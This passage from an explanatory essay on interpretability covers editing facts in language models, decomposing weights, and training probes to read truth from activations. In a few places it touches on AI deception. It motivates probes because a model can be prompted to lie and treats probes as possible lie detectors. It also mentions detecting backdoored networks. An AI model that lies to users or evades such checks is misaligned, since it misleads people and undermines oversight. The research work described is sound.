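$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, by changing its value from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

| Landmark | Key | Value before | Overlap with edited key | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) |
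| Notre-Dame | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0) | 0 | (0.5, 0) |
| Louvre | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (0.4, 0.6) |

Notre-Dame's value doesn't change because its key is perpendicular to the Eiffel Tower's. The Louvre's key has an overlap of 0.6 with the Eiffel Tower's, so its value shifts by 0.6 of the change, which is enough to switch its recalled location from Paris to Rome. If the overlap had been 0.4, the Louvre's value would have been (0.6, 0.4) and its recalled location would still have been Paris, but by a smaller margin than before.

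Replacing the row (1, 0) in the update with (1, −0.75) would still move the Eiffel Tower to Rome while leaving the Louvre's value unchanged. But it would shift Notre-Dame's value by 0.75 times the Eiffel Tower's change, in the opposite direction. The Louvre's key is 0.6 of the Eiffel Tower's plus 0.8 of Notre-Dame's, and a linear memory has to combine their values in the same proportions. Any edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's value must therefore change at least one of the other two. In the real method, the matrix $C$ helps direct these side effects to where they do the least harm on average, but it can't remove this constraint.

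The example also bears on the argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon, who inferred that no proposition had a separate role in Network A because the propositions shared weights. If a memory stores just two facts, at the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), every weight in the matrix contributes to recalling both facts, since neither key contains a zero. Changing the first fact's value from Paris to Rome changes all four weights, but the second fact's value stays the same because the keys are perpendicular. Two facts that share every weight can therefore still be separable, depending on how far their keys overlap.

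### More facts than dimensions

A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a space with 4,096 dimensions has room for 4,096. Language models appear to represent many more features than they have dimensions. They can do this by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, because a space with many dimensions has room for a vast number of them. Researchers call this arrangement superposition.

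Each feature in superposition interferes slightly with many others, which is tolerable if few are in use at once. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a toy construction that fits 64 separate circuits into layers 21 units wide, which works because only one circuit is active at a time. Language is suited to superposition because a given sentence involves few topics. A sentence about the Eiffel Tower, for example, rarely has anything to do with basketball or photosynthesis.

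Editing one fact in this kind of memory slightly shifts nearly all the others. Whether the model's answer about another fact changes depends on how much the two facts' keys overlap and how strongly the model favoured its original answer. Facts about similar subjects are most at risk because their keys tend to be similar.

### Where an edit works and where the fact is

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that causal tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit. In GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, ROME normally edits layer 6 because causal tracing points there on average, but the best layer was often a different one. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should also predict the best layer to edit. ROME's success is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that facts are stored in middle feed-forward layers.

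A successful edit is good evidence that a layer can control the answer, but poor evidence that the layer held the original fact. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an edited layer can add strong support for Rome after an earlier layer has added support for Paris. The edit may succeed because the support for Rome is stronger, even if the old fact is still in the weights.

Dai and colleagues proposed an even more local theory in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), where they looked for individual hidden units that express particular facts. But single units often respond to several unrelated things. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, neurons, attention heads and whole layers do not always match one interpretable computation. If a researcher changes the answer about the Eiffel Tower by altering one unit, that unit affects the answer, but other units may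 affect it too, and the same unit may also affect unrelated answers.

Hochman and colleagues studied how many layers a model needs to recall a fact. For both Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, they took 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They also ran a matching prompt about another subject, such as Bill Gates. They then let Merkel's vector pass through only a few chosen layers and used the activations from the Gates run everywhere else. If the model still answered "German", the omitted layers were not necessary. They repeated this to find, for each fact, a set of layers from which none could be dropped without changing the answer.

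A single layer was almost never enough. The average path had 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the initial word vector as a step. Paths skipped layers for 78.6% of facts in Qwen but 33.1% in Llama, so "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen better. The finished vector did not always contain the whole fact. When the researchers gave Llama's later layers only that vector, with Gates's activations in all the earlier layers, Llama still gave the right answer in about 56% of cases.

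The same search found a second path for about 80% of facts in Llama and 83% in Qwen, which was longer and ran through deeper layers. It is unclear whether the models use these second paths in normal operation or only when an experimenter blocks the usual one. Even if they are only backups, they complicate any test that works by deletion. Hochman and colleagues suggest that they also help explain Hase and colleagues' result. If recall takes several necessary steps, an edit can succeed by interrupting any of them, wherever the fact comes from.

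### What else an edit changes

Edits also do damage that the first benchmarks did not detect. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, review earlier studies in which edited models lost unrelated facts, contradicted themselves or became worse at reasoning. To find out why, they built an artificial world of 2,048 numbered entities arranged in three circular orders. Each fact states which entity is one to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another. They trained a small transformer on these facts, and its internal vectors for the entities formed rings.

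The researchers then used ROME to change a single fact. The rings became distorted, sometimes beyond recognition, and more so when the edit moved an entity farther from its original place. The model also lost facts that the researchers hadn't edited, including ones it had previously inferred from other facts. Llama and Mamba, two families of ordinary language models, showed similar distortions in their vectors for the days of the week.

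A ring is an extreme case, because moving one entity contradicts what the model has learned about its neighbours. The Eiffel Tower's location is tied to fewer other facts. It is also unclear what a perfect edit should leave unchanged. Nishi and colleagues ask what should follow if a model learns that Reggie Miller, not Michael Jordan, was basketball's most valuable player in 1998. Perhaps it should conclude that Jordan's team missed the finals that year, or that Miller played for that team. We would expect anyone who changed their mind about one fact to change some related beliefs too. The distortion of the rings is more worrying because it destroyed the structure the model would have needed to work out the consequences.

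### Splitting the weights into parts

Some researchers start with the weights and try to divide them into natural parts, instead of starting with a fact and looking for a place to change it, as editors do. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, require that the parts be simple, that they add up to the original weights, and that the network use as few of them as possible on any given input. If a language model could be divided this way, and one part served only to recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, critics of Ramsey and colleagues would have something close to the hidden code they were looking for.

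The most complete attempt so far is the 2026 study by Bushnaq and colleagues, who decomposed a language model with 67 million weights into parts that are rank-one matrices, the kind of matrix ROME adds. They trained a second network to predict which parts matter at each position in a text, then removed the others in many combinations, including those chosen to do the most harm. Training penalised any change this caused in the model's output. Of the 9,972 parts in use at the end, the model needed an average of 205, or 2.1%, at any one position, a far smaller share than Network A needed.

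The split between necessary and unnecessary parts is far from perfect. With only the necessary parts switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. A long enough search could also find combinations of supposedly unnecessary parts whose removal drastically changed the output. The detailed case studies concern closing brackets, pronouns and emoticons, so we don't yet know whether this method isolates individual facts.

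Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, decomposed the weights that GPT-2 small uses to complete two factual sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Two parts in the first feed-forward layer were active only for Bryant's name, and one only for "Woods". Suppressing either athlete's directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely for that athlete and had little effect on the model's answer for the other. The result is striking, particularly because this layer is much earlier than the one Meng and colleagues identified by tracing. But two sentences are a very small sample, even with a further check on 100 synthetic examples.

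After researchers suppressed the link from Woods to golf, the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". This fits what Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023, in which models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. In the key-value picture, a matrix that returns "golf" for the key "Tiger Woods" need not return "Tiger Woods" for the key "golf", so the model has to learn the second link separately. A person who believes that Woods is a famous golfer can normally use that belief to answer questions in either direction, so the items that researchers find in the weights may be smaller than beliefs.

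*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) divides weights by a different criterion, the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly a model's predictions get worse as its weights move in a given direction. Averaged over a large body of text, curvature is high for directions that affect predictions on many inputs and low for those that affect only a few. The researchers removed low-curvature directions from three feed-forward layers of OLMo-2 7B, an openly available model, and compared its performance before and after.

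| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Recalling facts depends more on these narrowly used directions than reasoning does, but much less than reciting text does. Among facts, accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%. The model seems to store rare facts in directions that little else uses, and common facts in more widely shared ones.

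### Reading a fact without running the model

All the experiments described so far run the model on text. Ideally, a researcher could learn what a model has encoded about Australia from its weights alone, because a model can be prompted to lie. No existing method does this for an arbitrary fact in a large model, but several do part of this.

The method that comes closest reads attention heads. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, multiply three matrices taken directly from the model:

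$$M = E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

Here $E$ contains the initial vectors for all tokens, $W_{VO}$ transforms what a head reads, and $U$ turns vectors into scores for tokens. Each entry of $M$ is an estimate of how much the head raises one token's score when it reads another. If "Paris" has one of the ten highest scores in the row for "France", "Cairo" in the row for "Egypt", and so on, the head helps to map countries to their capitals.

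The researchers checked these readings by switching heads off. Pythia 12B, another open model, originally answered 97% of questions about capitals correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they switched off the heads the method picked out, but only to 95% when they switched off the same number of random heads. Switching off the selected heads hardly changed performance on other tasks, which went from 89% to 90%. Attention heads evidently do more than copy what feed-forward layers have stored.

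This is strong evidence about the relation between countries and capitals, but weaker evidence about any one country. The method counts a head as implementing a relation even if the head ranks the right answer highly for only 15% of the pairs. "Canberra" and "Sydney" could both score in the top ten for "Australia", and the method has no rule for combining many heads into the model's final answer. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers and handles only facts that link one token to another.

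Other methods read only the change in a model's weights, which is easier because most of what the model knows cancels out. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) classifies LoRA updates, which are compact sets of weight changes that adapt a model to a new task. It works without running the adapted model, but it predicts general attributes and performance, not single facts.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that, given only a model altered with ROME or a close variant, names the new object, such as "Berlin", with an accuracy of 88 to more than 99%, depending on the model. The method runs the network on the same five meaningless tokens every time. Removing the strongest rank-one components of the altered matrix also undid many edits, restoring the original answer in up to 94% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 63% for Qwen2.5. Both results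 depend on the fact that such edits make the new object unnaturally prominent in the matrix. A fact learned in ordinary training would not stand out like this.

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) attempted the harder task with facts that a model had learned from examples. They added each weight update to a copy of Qwen3-14B and trained the copy to describe what the update had taught, with no hint of the subject in the prompt. They used only facts that the original model could recall after the update but not before, so the update must have contained the information. Even with 100 attempts per update, the trained copy produced a correct description for 2% of new facts, compared with 16% of new behaviours.

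Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, gave a language model the complete weights of other networks, each with only about 2,000 weights. The model learned to answer questions about anomalies and could often identify which networks contained a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger. It could also predict a network's outputs with 99% accuracy, but only when it worked through the matrix multiplications one at a time and ordinary software did the remaining steps, which is an indirect way of running the network. The researchers expect that feeding in all the weights would become impractical for networks with more than a few million.

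### Whether the 1990 description fits

Current language models clearly have the widely distributed encoding that Ramsey, Stich and Garon described. Recalling one fact takes several layers, and attention heads throughout the network can contribute to one relation. Most of the models' individual units also have no natural interpretation. Some feed-forward units respond to recognisable patterns and some attention heads have describable functions, but nobody has found a general scheme in which each unit represents one thing.

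Their conclusion does not follow, at least for language models. It makes sense to ask whether a particular fact helped produce a model's answer, and researchers can often find out. They can change what a model outputs about the Eiffel Tower while leaving most other answers the same, or suppress Tiger Woods's link to golf while leaving Kobe Bryant's link to basketball almost intact. The relevant parts are directions in a space of weights, so examining the weights one by one would not reveal them.

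These parts still fall short of propositional modularity because they overlap, may have substitutes elsewhere in the network, and often work in only one direction. Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense fits better, because it requires only a common mechanism behind the answers about a given subject. Even this is a little uncertain, since Hochman and colleagues found second paths, which means a model could have two such mechanisms for the same fact.

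If Chalmers is right that standing beliefs would be found in the weights, a belief about the Eiffel Tower would probably be a set of overlapping directions across several layers. Researchers who already suspect what a belief is can test for it by intervening on the weights and checking how the model's answers change. They cannot yet read beliefs from the weights alone, so most attempts to find out what a model has encoded start from its activations.

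## Reading truth and falsehood from activations with probes

The most common way to read a model's activations is with a probe, which is a small classifier. Researchers give the model thousands of statements that they know to be true or false, record its activations for each, and train the probe to predict from the activations alone whether each statement is true. If the probe can also correctly classify statements outside its training data, the activations must contain something that correlates with truth.

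With such a probe, someone could give the model "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia", see which one the probe marks as true, and compare that with the model's answer to a user. But many other properties correlate with truth in a list of simple sentences, and a probe may have learned to detect one of those instead.

### From a list of statements to a classifier

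Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, assembled 6,084 statements on six topics. Most came from tables of cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies. "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and a false version takes its number from another element's row: "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth topic, general scientific facts, they used ChatGPT to write the statements and two people to check them. The procedure was then:

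1. Enter each statement on its own, and record the model's activations at the last token in a chosen layer.
2. Train the probe on the activations and labels for five of the topics.
3. Test it on the sixth topic, and repeat until every topic has been the test.

A probe is less likely to pass by accident if it is tested on a topic left out of its training. A probe trained on statements about elements might do well on other statements about elements by learning which numbers go with which elements, but that wouldn't help it with statements about animals.

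Researchers read the activations at the last token, the only one with access to the whole statement, and it helps if that token is a full stop. When Marks and Tegmark (2023) read the last word instead in *The Geometry of Truth*, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, so statements ending in "China" were grouped together whether or not they were true. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) measured the effect on pairs of sentences that differ only in their final word, using AUC, the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Without the full stop, the average AUC across six models was 0.534 on the initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them. With the full stop, the AUC at that stage has to be 0.5, because every sentence ends in the same token.

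The best layer varies between models. Azaria and Mitchell got their best results from layer 20 of 32 in Meta's OPT-6.7b and layer 16 of 32 in Llama 2 7B. Trying many layers and reporting the best one overstates a probe's performance, since one may do well by luck. To measure this effect, Vicidomini repeated the whole search with scrambled labels. The best layer then averaged an AUC of 0.588, compared with 0.938 for the real labels.

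### Two methods that use labels

Logistic regression is the standard way to fit a probe. It converts an activation vector $x$ into a probability that the statement is true:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training chooses the vector $\theta$ and the constant $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\,\big]$$

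where $y_i$ is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. This penalises confident mistakes most heavily. If the resulting $\theta$ separates true from false statements in general, and not just in the training data, it is a truth direction.

Azaria and Mitchell used a slightly more powerful probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers that ends in the same formula. On held-out topics, its average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, using the best layer for each. When they gave OPT a few labelled examples and had it judge the statements itself, its accuracy was about 54%, hardly better than guessing. The activations evidently contained information that OPT's answers did not reflect. The probe was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written, scoring 56 to 64% depending on the layer. Raising the threshold for classifying a sentence as true increased the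 best layer's accuracy to 71%.

Marks and Tegmark recommend something simpler, which needs no optimisation. They average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}, \qquad p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

Marks and Tegmark centre the activations so that a score of zero falls between the true and false statements, then take $\theta$ to be the direction from the mean activation of the false statements to that of the true ones. They prefer this method to logistic regression because logistic regression looks for the best boundary between the groups, which may not give the best direction for truth. Suppose the activations also vary with how formal a sentence is, and the direction for formality overlaps with the direction for truth. Logistic regression then tilts its $\theta$ to reduce the effect of formality on the classification.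 This can improve accuracy, but $\theta$ no longer points from false to true. For test data that resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark make a similar correction separately. They replace the score $\theta \cdot x$ for an activation $x$ with $\theta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$, where $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each group.

Their most impressive result is that probes trained only on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", also worked on statements about Spanish vocabulary. Accuracy was above 95% in the 13- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 2. It is hard to think of a superficial feature that goes with truth in both arithmetic and Spanish.

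They also tested whether the probes were detecting how probable a text was. In the larger model, probability and truth are positively correlated for plain statements about cities but negatively correlated for negated ones, since "France" is a very likely but false continuation of "The city of Paris is not in". Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where probability and truth diverge, so probability cannot be all that the truth probes detected. Adding the difference-of-means direction to the activations also made the models label false statements as true, which suggests that the models use this direction.

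### A method that uses no labels

Labels are a problem when the aim is to read a model on questions that people cannot yet answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no labels. It turns each yes-no question into two texts, $x^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "No". One of the two must be right, but the method is given no information about which.

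The texts differ in truth, but also in whether they end in "Yes" or "No". To remove the second difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then search for a probe that minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its denial. A probe could keep it small by giving everything a probability of 0.5, so the second term penalises that.

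| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the method averages $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ and compares the result with 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true", because a probe with all its answers reversed can achieve an equally low loss. Burns and colleagues evaluated each probe with whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

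Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2% of the time. That was slightly better than the models' own answers, which were right 67.2% of the time after an adjustment to remove a bias towards one option, and worse than logistic regression with labels, which reached 83.7%. The method's accuracy was only 61.7% for GPT-J, the one model in the study built like today's chatbots.

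A second test is closer to checking a model's honesty. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one, to prompt the models to continue the pattern. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe reading its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so this result depends largely on one model.

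### What happened with "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether the first of these probes, Azaria and Mitchell's, handles negation. A probe that marks "The earth orbits the sun" as true should mark "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as false. They rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30B, a larger model, and tested it on plain statements and their negations. The ranges below cover three late layers.

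| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negations, after training on plain statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negations, after adding negated statements on one other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than random guessing. The probe had learned something about the negated facts, but it tended to misclassify them.

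A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's activations for four statements are the points below, and we fit a probe by difference of means. A positive probe score means "true".

| Statement | Label | Activation | Score after training on plain statements | Score after training on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | True | (1, 2) | 10 | 2 |
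| Sydney is the capital of Australia | False | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia | True | (1, −2) | −6 | 2 |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia | False | (−1, 2) | 6 | −2 |

With the two plain statements alone, the direction is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4), which classifies both plain statements correctly but misclassifies both negations. With all four statements, the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones average (−1, 0), so the direction is (2, 0), which classifies all four correctly.

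The first number in each activation tracks truth. The second is positive whenever the sentence mentions Canberra, the city that goes with "capital of Australia", whether or not the sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models may have a feature like this, which they call close association. Among plain statements, association and truth coincide, so a probe can use either number to classify them. Here it relies on association because that number varies more.

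Adding a few negated statements to the training data is not enough to fix this. If a fraction $f$ of the training statements are negated, with equal numbers true and false, the direction becomes $(2,\, 4-8f)$, and the score for "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" is $-6+16f$. The probe gets the negations right only if $f$ is greater than 0.375. In Levinstein and Herrmann's second test, the data included 550 negated statements and about 16,000 plain ones. Their probe was a neural network rather than a difference of means, so the threshold does not apply directly, but the imbalance may explain much of the poor result.

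### Separating truth from polarity

Whether a statement is affirmative or negated is called its polarity. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, model the activation for a statement as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau\, p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for the statement's topic and type, $\tau$ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and $p$ is 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The general truth direction $t_G$ leads from false statements to true ones whatever their polarity. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ does the same when statements are affirmative, but runs the opposite way when they are negated. In the Australian example, $\mu$ is zero, $t_G$ is (1, 0) and $t_P$ is (0, 2).

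A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction $t_G + t_P$. A true negation lies at $t_G - t_P$ from its average, so its score along that direction is

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

The probe therefore gets negations backwards when $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, and right when it is shorter. In the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations in the early layers, at about a right angle to it in later ones, and the same later still. The equation predicts this pattern if $t_P$ starts out longer than $t_G$ and ends up shorter. This change in length can't fully explain the failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann still found it when they probed some of the last layers of their model.

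Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from affirmative and negated statements on several topics, using Llama 3 8B and three other models. On topics not used in training, $t_G$ classified both kinds of statement well as true or false, while $t_P$ did well on the affirmative ones but got nearly all the negated ones wrong. Their classifier, built from $t_G$, was 94% accurate on new topics. Logistic regression did just as well when trained on the same balanced data, so the choice of statements seems to have mattered more than the method.

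Accuracy was lower for statements joined by "and" or "or", which were absent from the training data, at 75% compared with 70% for logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues also found that true and false statements about cities remained separable after they removed both directions from the activations. Some features therefore correlate with truth only within one topic, and a probe trained on a single topic may rely on them.

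Vicidomini found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller and newer model. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it usually scored false negated statements above true ones. The general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated statements. The failure on negations now looks like a problem with the data used to train early probes, one that researchers know how to avoid. But they found it because negation is easy to test, and a probe could depend on some other feature that nobody has thought to vary.

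Another of Vicidomini's results bears on whether probes detect anything about the model. A single direction had an AUC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of statements about well-known facts, but 0.792 on 250 pairs from CounterFact. The model completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly, and a probe that detects what a model has encoded should do worse where the model has encoded less. The two sets also differ in subject and wording, so missing knowledge may not explain the whole drop. A single direction evidently does not work equally well for all kinds of statement. When Vicidomini mixed CounterFact with a set of common misconceptions, its AUC fell to 0.638, although logistic regression on the full activations still reached 0.841.

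### Other properties that flip under negation

The consistency method builds negation into its loss, which avoids the problem with "not", at least in the Australian example. Each plain statement and its negation form a pair, and a probe with a single direction can make the probabilities in both pairs add up to one only if it ignores the second number. The method therefore finds the first axis without any labels.

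With real activations, Levinstein and Herrmann got a loss close to zero, but an accuracy of only 50 to 57%, where 50% was the lowest possible score. In the last layer, their probe gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had learned to detect negation. A perfect negation detector has a loss of exactly zero, because it always gives a plain statement a probability of one and its negation a probability of zero, which add up to one and leave no uncertainty.

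Subtracting the averages is supposed to prevent this, and for a probe with a single direction it removes the most obvious way it could happen. But the probes in these results had a hidden layer of 100 units, so they could separate two groups even when the groups had the same average. A better normalisation or a simpler probe might avoid this particular mistake.

An unsupervised probe trained to find a property that flips under negation may not find truth, because many other properties also flip. For everyday facts, most people believe either a statement or its denial, so a probe for "most people believe this" would also have a loss near zero. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed experimentally that unsupervised methods can find another prominent feature instead of knowledge. They expect future methods of this type to have trouble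 telling a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

Probes trained with labels have a related weakness. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and Levinstein and Herrmann point out that such statements also tend to be easy to verify, widely believed and acceptable to say. A probe that detected one of those properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests but fail on the statements that matter most, such as a true claim that hardly anyone believes.

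### Made-up towns and the edge of truth

A probe also depends on which training statements are labeled untrue. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied this in 16 openly available models, using a framework called P-StaT. Besides true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, they used two kinds of statement that are neither. Some were about well-known fiction, such as the location of the cartoon town Bikini Bottom. Others, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates," were about things the researchers had invented.

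They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabeled the invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and counted how many of the test statements that were actually true it no longer classified as true. They repeated this with the fictional statements and with random numbers in place of activations.

| Statements relabelled as true | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
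|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 2.1% | 4.5% | 32.7% |
| Fictional | 0.4% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| Random numbers | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% |

The percentages are shares of all the true test statements, pooled across the 16 models. The first probe had accepted only about 70% of the true statements about word meanings, so the 32.7% figure means that the second probe rejected nearly half of those.

Dies and colleagues call these changes retractions of beliefs, which is misleading for this part of the study because only the probe changed, while the models and their activations for each test statement stayed the same. The results measure how much a verdict of "true" depends on which examples the probe was trained to classify as not true. For word meanings, it depends on them heavily. The models may represent "Dostab is a scencer" in much the same way as a correct definition of a rare word. The word-meanings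 data also contained more invented statements than true ones, unlike the other two sets, so relabelling the invented statements changed more of the training data. That probably doesn't explain everything, because relabelling the fictional statements, which were about 70% as numerous as the invented ones, had only about an eighth of the effect.

In a second experiment, Dies and colleagues put 100 invented statements in the prompt and then asked the models whether a true statement was true, false or neither. The models changed their verdicts on 36.3% of the true statements about cities, 27.1% of those about medicines and 21.4% of those about word meanings. Invented statements again changed more verdicts than fictional ones, but the order of the subjects was reversed. Statements about cities had the most stable probe readings but the least stable answers, so a stable reading does not guarantee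 that a model will keep its answer.

### A sentence that every truth probe gets wrong

Better data might fix all these failures. Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, argues that there is one failure it cannot fix, and that no probe can capture truth completely. The argument uses a sentence about the probe itself: "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE."

If the sentence is true, the probe wrongly marks it as false, and if the sentence is false, the probe wrongly marks it as true. The argument doesn't depend on how the probe works, so it applies to probes that use curved boundaries or large classifiers as well as those that use a single direction. It only requires a language that can describe the probe and its outputs, which English can. The argument is a version of the logician Alfred Tarski's result that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a complete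 definition of truth for its own sentences.

Scoring truth between 0 and 1 only partly avoids the liar paradox. If "This sentence is not true" has truth score $v$, its score should also be $1-v$, which is consistent when $v$ is 0.5. But "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5" brings the paradox back, because the sentence is false if its score is 0.5 and true if its score is any lower. Ruling out such sentences means giving up precise statements about scores.

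Jansma tried some of these sentences on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 ordinary test sentences and also handled "This sentence is written in English", but its scores for the paradoxical sentences varied widely. This result illustrates the argument but adds little to it, because the model had no information about the probe and so its activations could not have reflected what the probe would do.

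This argument about truth is sound, but it matters little in practice. It guarantees a mistake only on sentences about the probe's own outputs, so a probe could still correctly classify every statement about capital cities.

Self-reference is even less of a problem for a probe that is meant to capture what a model believes. Take the sentence "The belief probe does not mark this sentence as believed", and suppose that the probe is always right about the model's beliefs. If the model believes the sentence, the probe marks it as believed, so the sentence is false and the model has a false belief. If the model doesn't believe it, the probe doesn't mark it, so the sentence is a truth that the model doesn't believe. Neither case is contradictory. We would get a contradiction only if we also assumed that the model believes all truths and no falsehoods, which nobody does. Levinstein and Herrmann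 likewise accept that an internal state can count as a belief only if it can be false.

The distinction between truth probes and belief probes also matters for ordinary sentences. If a model has encoded Sydney as the capital of Australia and gives that answer, a perfect truth probe would mark "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, and the model's honest error would look like a lie. A belief probe would have to mark Sydney as the capital, as the model does. But researchers train probes on labels that record the truth, so they can only hope that the probe will match the model's judgement where the two differ. No test on facts the model has right can tell the two kinds of probe apart, because both should give the same results.

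### One reading for one input

Even a probe that read the model's judgement perfectly would have a further limit. If $h_W(s)$ is the activation that a model with weights $W$ produces for a text $s$, the reading is

$$r(s) = p\big(h_W(s)\big)$$

The probe takes in one activation vector, which depends on both the weights and the text. If standing beliefs are in the weights, as Chalmers suggests, the probe measures only their effect on the activations for one text, just as Harry's answer to one question about plaid ties is a single expression of an opinion he holds all year.

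Some of Azaria and Mitchell's readings for OPT-6.7b show how much the sample can depend on the wording.

| Statement | Probability of truth, according to the probe |
|---|---|
| Kevin Durant is a basketball player | 0.99 |
| Kevin Duarnt is a basketball player | 0.71 |
| Kevin Durant is basketeer | 0.05 |
| Kevin Durant is a baseball player | 0.0001 |

"Basketeer" is a rare word for a basketball player, so the first and third statements report the same fact. If each number directly measured what the model had encoded about Durant's sport, the same weights would both encode and not encode that he is a basketball player. More probably, the model had encoded the fact but had not learned the word. The probe's output alone cannot distinguish a missing fact from an unfamiliar word, because it combines everything that went into processing the sentence into one number.

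A strong probe reading of "true" also doesn't show that the model had already stored anything about the statement. Marks and Tegmark's data include 1,980 statements of the form "x is larger than y", and the activations separate the true ones from the false ones. A model doesn't need to store each comparison, because it can work out the answer while reading. The probe then detects an occurrent judgement, one that didn't exist until the model processed the sentence. The same may happen with a sentence about Australia, if the model derives the answer from other things it has encoded.

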